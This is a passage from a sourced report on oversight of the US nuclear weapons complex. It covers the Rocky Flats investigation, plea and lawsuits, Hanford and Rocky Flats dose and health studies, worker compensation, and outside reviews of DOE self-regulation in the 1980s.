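The alleged night burning caused the most alarm because the smoke could have carried plutonium over the Denver area. FBI agents said their infrared images showed the incinerator in use on December 9, 10 and 15. After years of investigation, prosecutors told the court that nobody had run it in breach of DOE's shutdown order. Hassler (1994), in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, reports that the lead prosecutors and the lead EPA agent disagreed with Lipsky about the burning. Rocky Flats Facts'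 *Suspicions Confirmed*, a blog post by a plant insider, cites an expert who told the Justice Department that the heat probably came from the building's heating system.

Hassler had worked on the prosecution and the blogger defends the plant, so neither is neutral. But the prosecutors had little reason to drop their most sensational charge if they could prove it. The grand jurors dated one burning of hazardous waste to February 26, 1989, but sources disagree about the dates of the shutdown, so it is unclear whether that burn violated the order.

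Records from the time do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that the raid discovered plutonium in the plant's ventilation ducts. NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*, published by a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says the raid uncovered 62 pounds of it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (1990) instead attributes the finding to measurements used by a consulting firm, Scientech, in a study of the risk of an accidental chain reaction, and to later examinations at the plant. The grand jurors listed the plutonium in the ducts among the matters they had not investigated.

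A technical safety review, not the criminal search, found the plutonium. The Secretary of Energy suspended plutonium work in late 1989 after the discovery. The plutonium was dangerous enough that the Safety Board wanted DOE to have a plan for it before restarting production.

### The guilty plea and the grand jury's report

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear prosecutors' evidence in secret and decide whether to bring charges. No defense lawyer takes part. The court summoned 23 people for the Rocky Flats case in August 1989, and over the next two years they heard 110 witnesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993).

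Some of the testimony described deliberate deception, which an audit of the plant's paperwork would probably have missed. Rockwell mixed sludge from a waste pond with cement to make large blocks called pondcrete, and stored thousands of them outdoors in plastic-lined cardboard boxes. Many never hardened, and some leaked. A worker testified that his foreman told him to cap soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector testified that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the blocks. If both men were right, Rockwell's managers were hiding problems from DOE as well as from the public.

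The grand jurors also investigated a February 1989 spill of chromic acid, a toxic chemical. The acid got into the plant's sewage works, and Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto frozen fields, where much of it ran off. The grand jurors concluded that Rockwell sprayed the water to avoid the bad publicity of sending colored water directly into a reservoir that supplied the town of Broomfield. Rockwell took two days to tell DOE about the spill and nearly a week to tell the state and the EPA.

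By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to charge five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself and EG&G, the company that had replaced it. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea with Rockwell for nine months. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors under the hazardous waste law and the Clean Water Act. It agreed to pay $18.5 million, of which $2 million went to Colorado. Prosecutors said the fine was four times the previous record for a hazardous waste case, and that Rockwell was the first DOE contractor to pay its own fine instead of passing it to taxpayers. The People's Atlas puts the fine at less than 1 percent of Rockwell's annual sales.

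The plea established that the ten offenses had occurred, but it left the wider story untested because no witness faced public cross-examination. The fullest official account was the prosecutors' sentencing memorandum, which they let Rockwell review in draft. Peter Murtha, a Justice Department lawyer, worried that a harsher version would raise questions about why no individuals faced charges and whether the fine was large enough. Barry Hartman, who headed the department's environment division, had Murtha soften several passages.

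The grand jurors wanted to publish a report of their own findings. Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, supported the idea and warned his superiors that the jurors would write one even if the Justice Department refused. The department refused in November 1991 because it read the law as allowing such reports only about organized crime. The jurors then wrote the report without the prosecutors' help, and 19 of the 23 signed it.

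Judge Sherman Finesilver sealed the report. According to Hassler, the judge did so on the grounds that it accused identifiable people, relied on rumor and conjecture, and made charges that the evidence did not support. The Denver weekly *Westword* published excerpts in September 1992, and the judge released an edited version the following January. The complete text later appeared online. The Justice Department investigated the jurors for breaching secrecy but announced in October 1993 that it would take no action.

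The report is valuable because the jurors who wrote it had heard two years of sworn evidence, but it is one-sided. The people accused in it had no chance to respond, and disputed legal questions are presented as settled. Even Edith Holleman, a congressional lawyer who was sharply critical of the prosecutors, thought it unfit to publish as written. The Los Angeles Times blamed the faults mainly on the government's refusal to give the jurors professional help.

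### Why no individual faced charges

A House subcommittee chaired by Howard Wolpe investigated the plea. It questioned the prosecutors in closed hearings in September 1992 and published its report in January 1993.

Fimberg told the subcommittee that his team had expected to find rogue employees dumping waste in secret, but had instead found practices that DOE directed or tolerated and that Congress and the regulators had left unchallenged. He doubted that it was fair to punish someone for following the organization's norms. Wolpe replied that an organization's culture consists of the choices of individuals, and that accepting it as a defense would leave government agencies with no accountability. He compared the argument to the one defendants made at Nuremberg.

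The prosecutors also had a practical problem, because a manager on trial could have argued that the government had ordered the conduct it was prosecuting. No site in the country had a permit to store mixed waste permanently, so the plant could not operate without breaking the law. DOE, the regulators and Congress all knew this. The subcommittee conceded that Congress shared the blame.

Prosecutors also felt unable to prove the most serious allegations. Few employees cooperated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Fimberg, usually the most optimistic member of the team, called it an "extremely difficult, very problematic case".

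Holleman, the subcommittee's counsel, argued that the prosecutors had focused on the wrong crime and could have charged people with making false statements, such as the claim that the incinerator was recovering plutonium. According to the prosecutors' own memorandum, it had not done so since at least 1980. This is the critics' best point, because a false statement to a regulator is an offense even if the underlying waste problem has no lawful solution. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that a particular person knew the statement was false, and DOE's plant manager had signed one application during his first week without reading it. Norton maintained that the plea had not given up any charges against individuals, but Fimberg thought there might have been some basis for false-statement charges.

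The subcommittee also accused Justice Department headquarters of undervaluing environmental crime and undercutting the Denver prosecutors over the fine, but this claim is weaker. The subcommittee reported that a headquarters lawyer had said the government should pay Rockwell. Hassler shows that the lawyer worked in the Denver office, and that the prosecutor who reported the remark thought it was probably half a joke. One Denver prosecutor had wanted a fine of at least $21 million and the other $1 million, while the two from headquarters had wanted $4 million and $6 million. Norton testified that he could not recall any major disagreement with Washington. The Justice Department called the subcommittee's report misleading and inaccurate, according to Engineering News-Record's *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*.

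There is better evidence that Washington tried to limit what the public learned. Headquarters blocked an official grand jury report, and Hartman told the Attorney General that he had tried to have DOE's failures attributed to the period before Secretary Watkins took office. Hartman said he had simply followed the law on grand jury reports. Whatever his reasons, the Justice Department was deciding how much to publish about another federal department's failures.

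### The neighbors' lawsuit

Owners of nearby property sued Dow and Rockwell in *Cook v. Rockwell International* under Colorado law and the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents. They argued that plutonium from the plant had reached their land, and that this was both a trespass and a legal nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the use of property.

A jury found for the property owners in 2006. The trial judge approved about $177 million in compensation, $200 million in punitive damages and $549 million in interest, according to *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015), a decision of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Tenth Circuit threw out that judgment in 2010, holding that the trial judge had let the jury apply too loose a definition of a "nuclear incident", which a claim under the Price-Anderson Act requires.

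The owners then dropped the federal claim and asked for judgment on the nuisance verdict alone. The companies answered that the federal law blocked state claims of this kind. In June 2015 the appeals court rejected that argument, according to Morgan Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims*. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, saw "only injustice" in holding a second trial after the first had taken 15 years. He told the lower court to enter judgment promptly. That December the companies asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (Dow Chemical and Rockwell International, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2015), but they settled in 2016 for $375 million.

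Of these proceedings, only *Cook* put the evidence before a trial jury with both sides present, so it is a better test than the plea or the grand jury report of whether the plant had harmed its neighbors' property. It did not establish what radiation dose anyone had received. The prosecutors in the criminal case said that their evidence showed no effect on public health outside the plant from the conduct covered by the plea, but that they had not carried out a health survey.

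The lawsuit was also a weak deterrent. Dow's spokeswoman said DOE had indemnified the company, so the judgment would have "no financial impact on Dow", according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado's Rocky Flats Case*. The threat of prosecution may have had more effect. The grand jurors wrote that Rockwell decided to give up its contract in 1989 after its environmental director warned that continuing to operate would expose it to criminal charges.

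### Classified work and ordinary waste

Most of the conduct in the guilty plea was apparently never classified. Pondcrete stood on outdoor pads, treated sewage ran into public creeks, and the permit application was in a state office. The government was able to unseal a detailed affidavit within days, which suggests the allegations revealed few, if any, weapons secrets.

From January 1985 until the raid, according to the grand jurors, DOE refused virtually all requests by the state and the EPA to inspect the plant, citing either national security or a lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 DOE applied for a permit for a new incinerator but would not let the EPA check it against the application. The hazardous waste law allowed the President to exempt a plant in the interest of national security, but DOE never asked for an exemption. As a result, no one outside the department had to decide whether its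 security argument was sound.

The secrecy around the older incinerator is the hardest to judge. Rockwell handled plutonium in the same building, and DOE officials insisted that plutonium operations were secret. Some details probably deserved protection. But Rockwell's burning of hazardous waste there without a permit was not a weapons secret, and the official story about recovering plutonium helped to hide it. DOE also refused to tell the state how many drums of residues the plant held. The grand jurors later reported that there were about 4,500. The government had many reasons for suppressing their report, but it did not call the report a security risk.

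Self-regulation explains more of the record at Rocky Flats than classification does. When a new DOE manager arrived in 1985, the department had about 55 employees at the plant, only two of whom worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time. Rockwell drafted the evaluations that determined its own bonuses, and the DOE manager sent them on with few changes. The prosecutors wrote that DOE's local office "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell".

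Outside regulators sometimes knew of violations but lacked the power or the will to act on them. The grand jurors found that the state health department had known of violations since November 1985 but had neither publicized them nor sought criminal charges. An EPA supervisor told the jurors that the agency would have treated a private company much more aggressively, but that it could not take DOE to court.

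A prosecutor told the grand jurors that, under a Supreme Court decision, the Clean Water Act did not prohibit DOE or its contractors from discharging radioactive material into rivers and reservoirs, so the jurors left evidence of such releases out of their report. Although the case made Rocky Flats notorious as a nuclear scandal, it dealt mostly with chemicals and sewage, because those were what prosecutors could legally charge.

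The court process also made some information secret. When Holleman asked Lipsky whether he had evidence that DOE had ordered the incinerator to run during the shutdown, Lipsky replied that grand jury rules barred him from answering. Those rules protect people who may be innocent rather than weapons information, but they kept part of the evidence from Congress as effectively as classification would have.

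The investigation also did not extend to the rest of the weapons complex. Fimberg told the subcommittee that DOE had 16 plants, that Hanford and Savannah River were even worse than Rocky Flats, and that he saw no prosecutors or EPA agents pursuing them.

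## Dose and health studies: how much harm was hidden

Neither the criminal case at Rocky Flats nor the neighbors' lawsuit established how much radiation anyone had received. Researchers have tried to estimate people's doses from old records and computer models, a method called dose reconstruction. They can then check whether people with higher estimated doses became ill more often.

### From the smokestack to a person

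The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project began in 1987, the year after DOE released the first large set of documents on the plant's early emissions. DOE initially funded it, but an independent panel of scientists and community representatives directed the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took over the funding in 1993 (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002, *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*).

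The calculation had four steps:

1. Researchers estimated how much radioactive material the plant had released, and when. They put the total for iodine-131 at about 740,000 curies, with the largest releases in 1945, according to ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* (2002), a federal health agency's summary.
2. They used a weather model to estimate how much of it had settled at each location in a 75,000-square-mile area of Washington, Oregon and Idaho.
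3. They estimated how much had then passed into pasture, vegetables, fruit, meat and milk.
4. A program called CIDER combined those figures with a person's age, homes and diet to calculate a dose.

Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the researchers ran the calculation 100 times. In each run, the computer drew a plausible value for every uncertain quantity, such as the share of a cow's iodine that reached its milk. The project reported the middle of the 100 possible doses, as its *Project Overview* explains.

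In 1945, small children on farms near Hanford were exposed to iodine-131 through milk from their families' cows. To get plutonium quickly, Hanford's operators processed spent fuel after about 45 days of cooling, half the time that later became common, so roughly 2 percent of its iodine-131 remained. Wind carried iodine from the plant onto pastures, where cows ate it with the grass. It passed into their milk and then collected in the children's thyroid glands. Because a child's thyroid is small, the same amount of iodine gave it a larger dose than it would have given an adult's.

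According to *Radiation doses from Hanford Site releases to the atmosphere*, the project estimated a total thyroid dose of 230 rad for the most exposed child in its model, with the middle 90 percent of the runs ranging from 60 to 840 rad. In the least affected places, a child's estimated thyroid dose was below 0.07 rad. The project's highest estimate of an adult's whole-body dose from airborne releases between 1944 and 1992 was 1.2 rem, about what an average US resident now receives in two years.

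Few children could have received a dose near the top of that range. An early estimate for the ten counties around Hanford, which had about 270,000 people, put the median thyroid dose from milk at 1.7 rad. By the same estimate, between 1.5 and 2 percent of people, or roughly 4,000 to 5,400, received more than 100 rad. The project later lowered its highest estimates.

In the National Academies' *Overall Impressions*, expert reviewers doubted the value of focusing on the extreme case of an infant who drank only milk from a backyard cow or goat. They also noted that the project's diagrams suggested a hundredfold range of uncertainty. *Atmospheric Pathways*, from the same review, adds that the researchers had modeled the releases in much more detail than people's habits. They took their food figures from a single Department of Agriculture report and did not consider breastfeeding. Exposure also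 depended on the cows' feed, with milk from cows on fresh pasture causing three to five times as much exposure as milk from cows on stored feed.

### The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of thyroid disease among people who had lived near Hanford. The CDC hired the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, whose researchers used birth records to select 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven Washington counties. They chose this age group because young children had probably received the highest doses. They included some distant counties to compare high doses with low ones.

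The researchers traced nearly 94 percent of the group, and 3,440 people completed the examinations and gave enough information for the analysis. Participants had blood tests and an ultrasound scan, and two doctors examined each of them separately. Where possible, interviewers asked a participant's mother or another close relative where the participant had lived as a child and what milk they had drunk. The researchers could calculate doses for the 3,191 people who had lived in the area that CIDER covered, and the average dose was 17.4 rad.

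They then tested whether each disease became more common as the dose rose, using the equation:

P = A + B × D

P is the chance that a person has had the disease, and D is the person's thyroid dose from Hanford. A is the chance at zero dose, estimated separately for men and women, and B is the added chance per unit of dose. If Hanford's iodine caused the disease, B should be above zero.

Davis and colleagues tested 14 outcomes, including thyroid cancer, benign nodules and an underactive thyroid. None increased significantly with radiation dose. The only significant trend in the study was a slight fall in blood calcium at higher doses. Calcium levels stayed within the normal range, and the fall had no clear explanation.

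For thyroid cancer, the best estimate of B was 0.2 percentage points per 100 rad, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1.7 points. Multiplying B by the average dose and the number of people gives about one extra cancer at the best estimate and about nine at the upper limit. The researchers had confirmed only 14 cases among the people with dose estimates. The interval is wide partly because they adjusted it for testing so many outcomes, but the study still can't rule out that Hanford caused a substantial share of the thyroid cancers in the group.

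It is better evidence against a large effect. Before the full study, the researchers projected an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of 5 percentage points per 100 rad in thyroid tumors, benign and malignant combined. The upper limit they found was 2.2 points.

### The dispute over the doses

The CDC and the research center announced the draft findings in January 1999. People who had lived downwind of Hanford objected strongly. One of them writes in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* that reporters called for comment before the official release, because someone had leaked the conclusion from a congressional briefing. The conclusion shocked the writer, who had grown up in an exposed family whose members had all developed thyroid disease and cancer.

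A family's history of thyroid disease can't show whether Hanford caused it, because the disease is common everywhere. Almost 8 percent of the study's participants had a confirmed underactive thyroid, and ultrasound showed some abnormality in nearly half. Davis and colleagues judged these rates consistent with those in populations not exposed to Hanford's releases, but warned that such comparisons are imperfect because the populations differ in other ways.

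The more serious objection was that the doses were uncertain. The National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* called the study's epidemiologic methods "exceptionally good" but considered this uncertainty its one significant weakness. The reviewers thought the dose project had probably understated the uncertainty by leaving out factors such as how farmers fed their cows and where dairies sold their milk.

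The effect of a dose error depends on how many people share it. If the researchers underestimated Hanford's total release by a third, everyone's estimated dose would be a third too low. Their value for B would be wrong, but a real trend would still be visible. If a mother misremembered which milk her child drank, only that child's estimated dose would be wrong. Many such mistakes would mix high-dose and low-dose people together and tend to flatten a real trend. The Hanford study had both kinds of error, though *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* uses it as an important example of shared errors.

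Davis and colleagues replied that they had repeated the analysis with simpler measures of exposure that did not depend on CIDER, and had again found no link. Their simulations suggested that uncertainty in the doses had only modestly reduced the study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect). This is a reasonable defense, but the simulations relied on the dose project's own estimates of uncertainty, which the reviewers thought too small. The simpler measures were also weak, because children in the same district could have drunk very different milk.

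Fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests complicated the comparison further. Many participants' estimated thyroid doses from Nevada were at least as large as their doses from Hanford, so people with little exposure to Hanford were not an unexposed group. The researchers adjusted for this and got the same result. Their final report concluded that any effect was probably "too small to detect using the best epidemiologic methods available", not that Hanford had harmed no one.

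The study also did not answer the question for the nine Native American tribes and nations with land in the region. Many of their members ate traditional foods and moved with the seasons, which CIDER did not model. The researchers calculated that even a tribal study with 6,426 participants would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and they recommended against one.

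### Neighbors of Rocky Flats

Colorado's health department sponsored a similar reconstruction for Rocky Flats. RAC, the contractor for the second phase, reported in its summary, *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, that neighbors were exposed to plutonium mainly by breathing it in. The plutonium came from routine operations, the 1957 fire and the yard of leaking drums.

The drum yard caused the most contamination near the plant, according to *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data*, one of the project's reports. Releases to the air peaked in 1968 and 1969, after workers removed the drums and disturbed the soil. This supports the AEC laboratory's 1970 conclusion that the contamination came from the drums. The other important sources were the 1957 fire and soil that the wind lifted again in the 1970s.

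The 1957 fire was harder to reconstruct because there were few good measurements from outside the building. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* describes how, in the first phase, researchers combined the available environmental data with a model of the smoke's spread to estimate an upper bound on the plutonium release. In the second phase, they started instead from events inside the building.

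The researchers calculated the neighbors' lifetime cancer risk from plutonium as a range of probabilities. They did not count actual cancers, so the results can't confirm that the plant made any particular neighbor ill. Estimates for chemicals are even less certain, because there was very little monitoring around the plant for the toxic metal beryllium or the solvent carbon tetrachloride.

### Workers

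Evidence of harm to workers is stronger, largely because many wore badges that measured their radiation doses at the time. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) covers 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. About a third were American, and most of the US sites were part of the weapons complex, including Hanford, Savannah River and Oak Ridge.

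Earlier analyses of the same workers had found that the death rate from solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues, rose by 52 percent per 100 rad, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. For most types of leukemia the increase was 268 percent, a less precise figure because only 771 workers had died of these leukemias.

The average worker's dose was much lower, at about 1.8 rad. At that level, the estimated increase in solid cancer deaths is slightly under 1 percent. Researchers can detect an effect this small only in a very large group, and this one included more than 28,000 deaths from solid cancers.

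The doses in the study came mainly from radiation outside the body. Daniels and colleagues did not adjust for radioactive material that workers had inhaled or swallowed, so the results provide little evidence about the hazard of breathing plutonium. The estimated effect for solid cancers was smaller among people hired before 1958, although their average dose was about twice as high. One possible explanation is that early dose records were less accurate.

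### Federal compensation

Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act in 2000, and the Department of Labor began paying claims the following year. The program's first part covers cancer from radiation, lung disease from beryllium, and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, according to Claims Journal (2010). It offered $150,000 plus medical expenses, as reported in EHS Today's *$293 Million in Compensation Paid Out to Nuclear Weapon Workers*. A second part Congress added later covers illnesses from other toxic substances.

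By August 7, 2026, the two parts had paid $32.98 billion, split almost equally between compensation and medical bills (Hanauer 2026, *Department of Labor's Presentation*). The program had made 157,024 compensation payments in 119,005 cases.

These totals do not measure how many people the weapons complex made ill. For most radiation claims, officials estimate the worker's dose and the probability that it caused the cancer. They pay if the upper end of that probability estimate, the 99th percentile, is at least 50 percent. Congress chose this rule to give workers the benefit of the doubt.

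The 99th-percentile rule is generous, because it lets the program pay a worker whose cancer probably had a cause other than radiation. For radiation to be the more likely cause, it must at least double the worker's normal risk of that cancer. At the worker study's increase of 52 percent per 100 rad, doubling the risk would take about 190 rad, more than 100 times the average dose in the study. This is only an illustration, because the program uses different risk models for each type of cancer.

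Some workers can get compensation without a dose estimate. If the government can't reconstruct a group's doses accurately enough and radiation may have endangered their health, it can place them in a "special exposure cohort". A member who worked long enough and develops one of 22 listed cancers qualifies automatically, because the law presumes that the job caused it. Poor records can therefore make compensation easier to get, even though they weaken scientific studies. A recent addition covers workers at Savannah River from 1991 through 1993, so dose information was still inadequate for some workers long after the early Cold War.

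The program may also miss some real injuries. Workers or their survivors have to file a claim, and people who lived near the plants are not eligible unless they also worked there or in another covered job.

### How secrecy weakened the evidence

Documents leave little doubt that officials concealed Hanford's releases, but health studies provide much weaker evidence that the releases made neighbors ill. The evidence that radiation harmed workers is stronger, although the worker studies do not show that anyone hid the danger. The evidence for neighbors is weak partly because researchers could not study the releases while they were secret.

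Iodine-131 decays so quickly that by 1986, when DOE released the Hanford documents, researchers could no longer measure how much children had absorbed in 1945. After Chernobyl, by contrast, researchers could base thyroid doses on radioactivity measured in people within two months of the accident, according to *I-131 Dose Response for Incident Thyroid Cancers in Ukraine*.

The Hanford researchers had to rely on memories from about 50 years earlier. Only 62 percent of the people they examined had a mother or other relative who completed the telephone interview. For most of the others, the researchers used the participant's own limited information and standard assumptions about diet. At least 527 of the 5,199 people selected had died before they could take part. The researchers requested 1,259 sets of old medical records and received 795, although they thought their own examinations made a missed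 diagnosis unlikely.

Plutonium persists in soil, so scientists could still trace it around Rocky Flats in 1970. But soil samples can't show how much plutonium people breathed on a particular day. Radiological Assessments Corporation's *What Can Environmental Data Tell Us About Past Releases from Rocky Flats?* reports that good environmental data were lacking for the years when releases were highest.

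Secrecy did not cause all of these gaps. Hanford's scientists did not measure iodine in milk in 1945 because they did not yet know it was a danger. Earlier disclosure could not have supplied those measurements, but it would have let researchers interview parents while their memories were fresh and examine the children as they grew up.

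## What outside reviewers found about self-regulation, 1983 to 1992

The health studies began decades after the releases they examined. From the early 1980s, judges, congressional committees, government auditors and scientific panels reviewed the weapons plants while most were still running. These reviewers could demand answers from DOE, and some could read its internal records and visit the sites.

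Outside reviewers did much of this work before the FBI raided Rocky Flats in June 1989. GAO, Congress's auditor, called for closer supervision in its 1981 report *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history written for that board, counts 21 GAO reports on the complex between 1979 and 1987. In them, GAO consistently found that DOE's safety oversight needed to be more independent. Safety problems were also closing plants before the raid. In August 1988 DOE stopped making tritium at Savannah River, and within two months it shut a plutonium building at Rocky Flats after three people were exposed to radioactive material, according to Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats*.

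### The mercury losses at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used large amounts of mercury to separate a form of lithium for hydrogen bombs. On May 17, 1983, DOE released a report on how much of the mercury had gone missing. A small local newspaper, *The Appalachian Observer*, and the state health department had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to EBSCO's *Mercury releases in Oak Ridge, Tennessee*, an estimated 475,000 pounds had gone into a creek and the plant could not account for another 2 million.

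Sources disagree about how long DOE had known. EBSCO describes a study DOE commissioned in 1982, but Shriver and Cable, in *Government Reveals Oak Ridge Mercury Releases*, date the declassified report to 1977. If the 1977 date is right, the figures stayed secret for about six years.

*Y-12 and some leaders in 1980s, part 1* (2012), from the Y-12 National Security Complex's own historical series, defends the delay by arguing that the Cold War required secrecy and that employees kept the information to themselves, as their job demanded, until the rules changed. This argument has some force, because mercury figures might have revealed how much lithium the plant had processed. But, as with the contaminated fish at Hanford, officials could have given a warning without figures.

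The House Science and Technology Committee held a hearing that July. In November it reprimanded DOE and told the department to assess the health risk and accurately estimate the releases. GAO's *Mercury Cleanup at Oak Ridge* reports that DOE now estimates Y-12 released more than 700,000 pounds of mercury to the environment between 1950 and 1982. Another 1.3 million pounds are still unaccounted for. Declassification could not show the public where most of that missing mercury had gone, because DOE did not know.

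### *LEAF v. Hodel*

In September 1983 two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE over pollution from Y-12. Tennessee joined them. They argued that the plant was handling hazardous waste without the permit required by the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act and discharging pollution in violation of the Clean Water Act.

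The hazardous waste law covered federal facilities, but it did not apply to activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws were inconsistent. DOE claimed that this exempted Y-12 completely. Judge Robert Taylor rejected its three arguments in Taylor (1984), in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*:

- **State control.** DOE said the Atomic Energy Act barred states from regulating its activities. Taylor noted that Y-12 was already subject to state and local rules under several other environmental laws, and DOE did not deny it.
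- **Authority over safety.** DOE said the Atomic Energy Act gave it the power to set health and safety standards for its plants. Taylor agreed that it had this power but found nothing to make the power exclusive.
- **Secrecy.** DOE said the hazardous waste law would force it to disclose Restricted Data. Taylor accepted that such data would stay protected, but he said DOE had to prove that a conflict existed and had offered only an unsupported assertion.

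Taylor compared the secrecy argument to a private company's claim that waste rules would expose its trade secrets, which a court would not simply assume to be true. If DOE had a real security problem, it could ask the President for an exemption, but apparently it had not.

The Justice Department had reached a similar view two months earlier, when it sided with the EPA in a disagreement that DOE and the EPA had brought to it. Its *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) advised that DOE could escape a particular rule if it showed, case by case, that the rule conflicted with the protection of Restricted Data or prevented authorized nuclear work. The opinion also said that a state could not shut a weapons plant by refusing a permit if the refusal rested on a rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

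DOE had issued an internal order on chemical waste in December 1982. The order followed the EPA's regulations "to the extent practicable" but stated that the hazardous waste law did not bind DOE's nuclear facilities. So the dispute was partly about who would judge whether DOE had done enough.

The EPA had issued the plant a permit in 1974 for discharges at four points. Taylor's evidence showed that more than 200 other pipes emptied into Upper East Fork Poplar Creek, and that waste was also escaping from ponds and a burial ground. DOE argued that a permit for one discharge covered the rest unless someone had appealed against the permit in time, but Taylor disagreed.

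The judge found DOE in violation of both laws but imposed no fine and did not stop the work, because Y-12 was essential to national defense and DOE had agreed to reduce the harm. He ordered DOE to apply for the missing permits. The ruling left nuclear and radioactive waste under DOE's sole control, but it gave the EPA and the states some authority over the weapons complex. Congress widened their authority in 1986 by making clear that federal sites could go on the national list of the most contaminated places. DOE continued to regulate its own nuclear safety.

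### Uranium from Fernald

DOE temporarily shut its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, in December 1984, after disclosing that too much uranium dust had escaped through the ventilation system over three months. The plant was in farming country about 20 miles from Cincinnati.

Senator John Glenn of Ohio then led an investigation and hearings, which found a much larger problem. Over three decades, more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley. The plant could not document where another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in processing uranium, was. Operators had put about 5 million kilograms of mixed radioactive and chemical waste into pits and swamps, from which it could seep into groundwater. Concrete silos of waste were releasing radon, a radioactive gas. Nobody had precisely identified the contents of about 200,000 barrels and canisters.

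DOE itself announced the three-month release, so Fernald is not a simple case of concealment. But the 30-year total emerged only when a Senate committee asked for it. Glenn then asked GAO to look at other sites, and in 1986 GAO reported serious safety problems at nearly all the sites it examined.

### Production before safety

GAO's usual explanation was that DOE put production first. In 1985 it reported that the department emphasized contractors' production goals over environment, safety and health. In 1989 it found that some contractors had earned substantial bonuses while their plants had significant safety and environmental problems. *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Rezendes 1990), testimony by a senior GAO official, adds that DOE officials had acknowledged the emphasis on production.

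GAO also argued that a safety office inside DOE would struggle against this priority, because safety improvements and weapons production drew on the same departmental budget. When money was short, the people responsible for both had to trade one against the other, and GAO thought they would sacrifice safety. It therefore wanted an outside body whose funding did not depend on DOE.

Cold War officials' defense of the trade-off was that a delay in producing warheads could also endanger the country. Offenhauer writes that the officials considered it legitimate to put production first because of the urgency of the arms race. The reviewers did not try to calculate how much risk the extra output had been worth. Their evidence shows that DOE consistently favored production, but not that every such decision was wrong. The neglect eventually hurt production too. By March 1990, according to Rezendes,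 the country had virtually no ability to make nuclear material for weapons, because the plants at Savannah River, Rocky Flats and Hanford were all shut.

### Weak safety staff and reliance on contractors

In 1985 Energy Secretary John Herrington ordered a review of his department's environment, safety and health work. The resulting report called the work "a disgrace" and said people throughout the department saw the safety offices as having "no clout". From 1981 to 1984, the assistant secretary responsible for health and safety had also managed the national petroleum reserves and planned for energy emergencies. In September 1985 Herrington gave environment, safety and health their own assistant secretary.

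The explosion at the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986 led Herrington to ask the National Academies to examine DOE's largest reactors. A committee of experts, drawn mainly from the commercial and naval reactor fields, began work that August. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covers the four reactors that made material for weapons, one at Hanford and three at Savannah River. The committee read safety analyses, incident reports and correspondence, and visited the sites.

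The committee found that the reactors did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability. But they were aging badly, and the committee suspected that some at Savannah River had cracks caused by corrosion. DOE did not know how the reactors would behave in some severe accidents that civilian plants were designed to withstand, such as a loss of cooling water. DOE's reactors had filters to trap radioactive material instead of the heavy containment structures around civilian reactors, and the committee was unsure how much the filters would stop.

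The committee described DOE's management as "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". The department depended almost entirely on the companies to identify safety problems and propose remedies, partly because they had much more technical experience than its own staff. "Self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name for what happened at the reactors, because DOE was formally the regulator. But each contractor did much of the regulating, and DOE often lacked the expertise to tell whether the contractor's judgment was sound.

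Contractors had to write a safety analysis for each hazardous facility, describing possible accidents and the protections against them, and DOE was supposed to approve it. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1986) reports that DOE had not approved the analyses for three of the eight facilities examined, although a major accident at any of the three could have released significant amounts of radioactive material. The analyses also used different methods and design criteria, which made the plants hard to compare.

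DOE's policy was that its nuclear facilities should be at least as safe as comparable commercial ones. In July 1988 GAO found that the department had never clearly defined which commercial standards applied. Du Pont had not compared its Savannah River reactors with commercial criteria in detail since 1967, although a company manager said it had kept updating the reactors and believed they were as safe as commercial ones. When DOE checked the Savannah River reactors against 55 commercial design criteria in 1987, they did not fully meet 16. For example, the computers that triggered the backup shutdown system lacked the required earthquake qualification.

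Staffing helps explain the dependence. In 1993 GAO counted about 5,500 DOE field employees supervising 149,000 contract workers, or one for every 27. Many of those employees handled contracts and finance rather than safety. The department also had trouble recruiting specialists because the EPA, the states and private industry wanted them too, for their own cleanup work.

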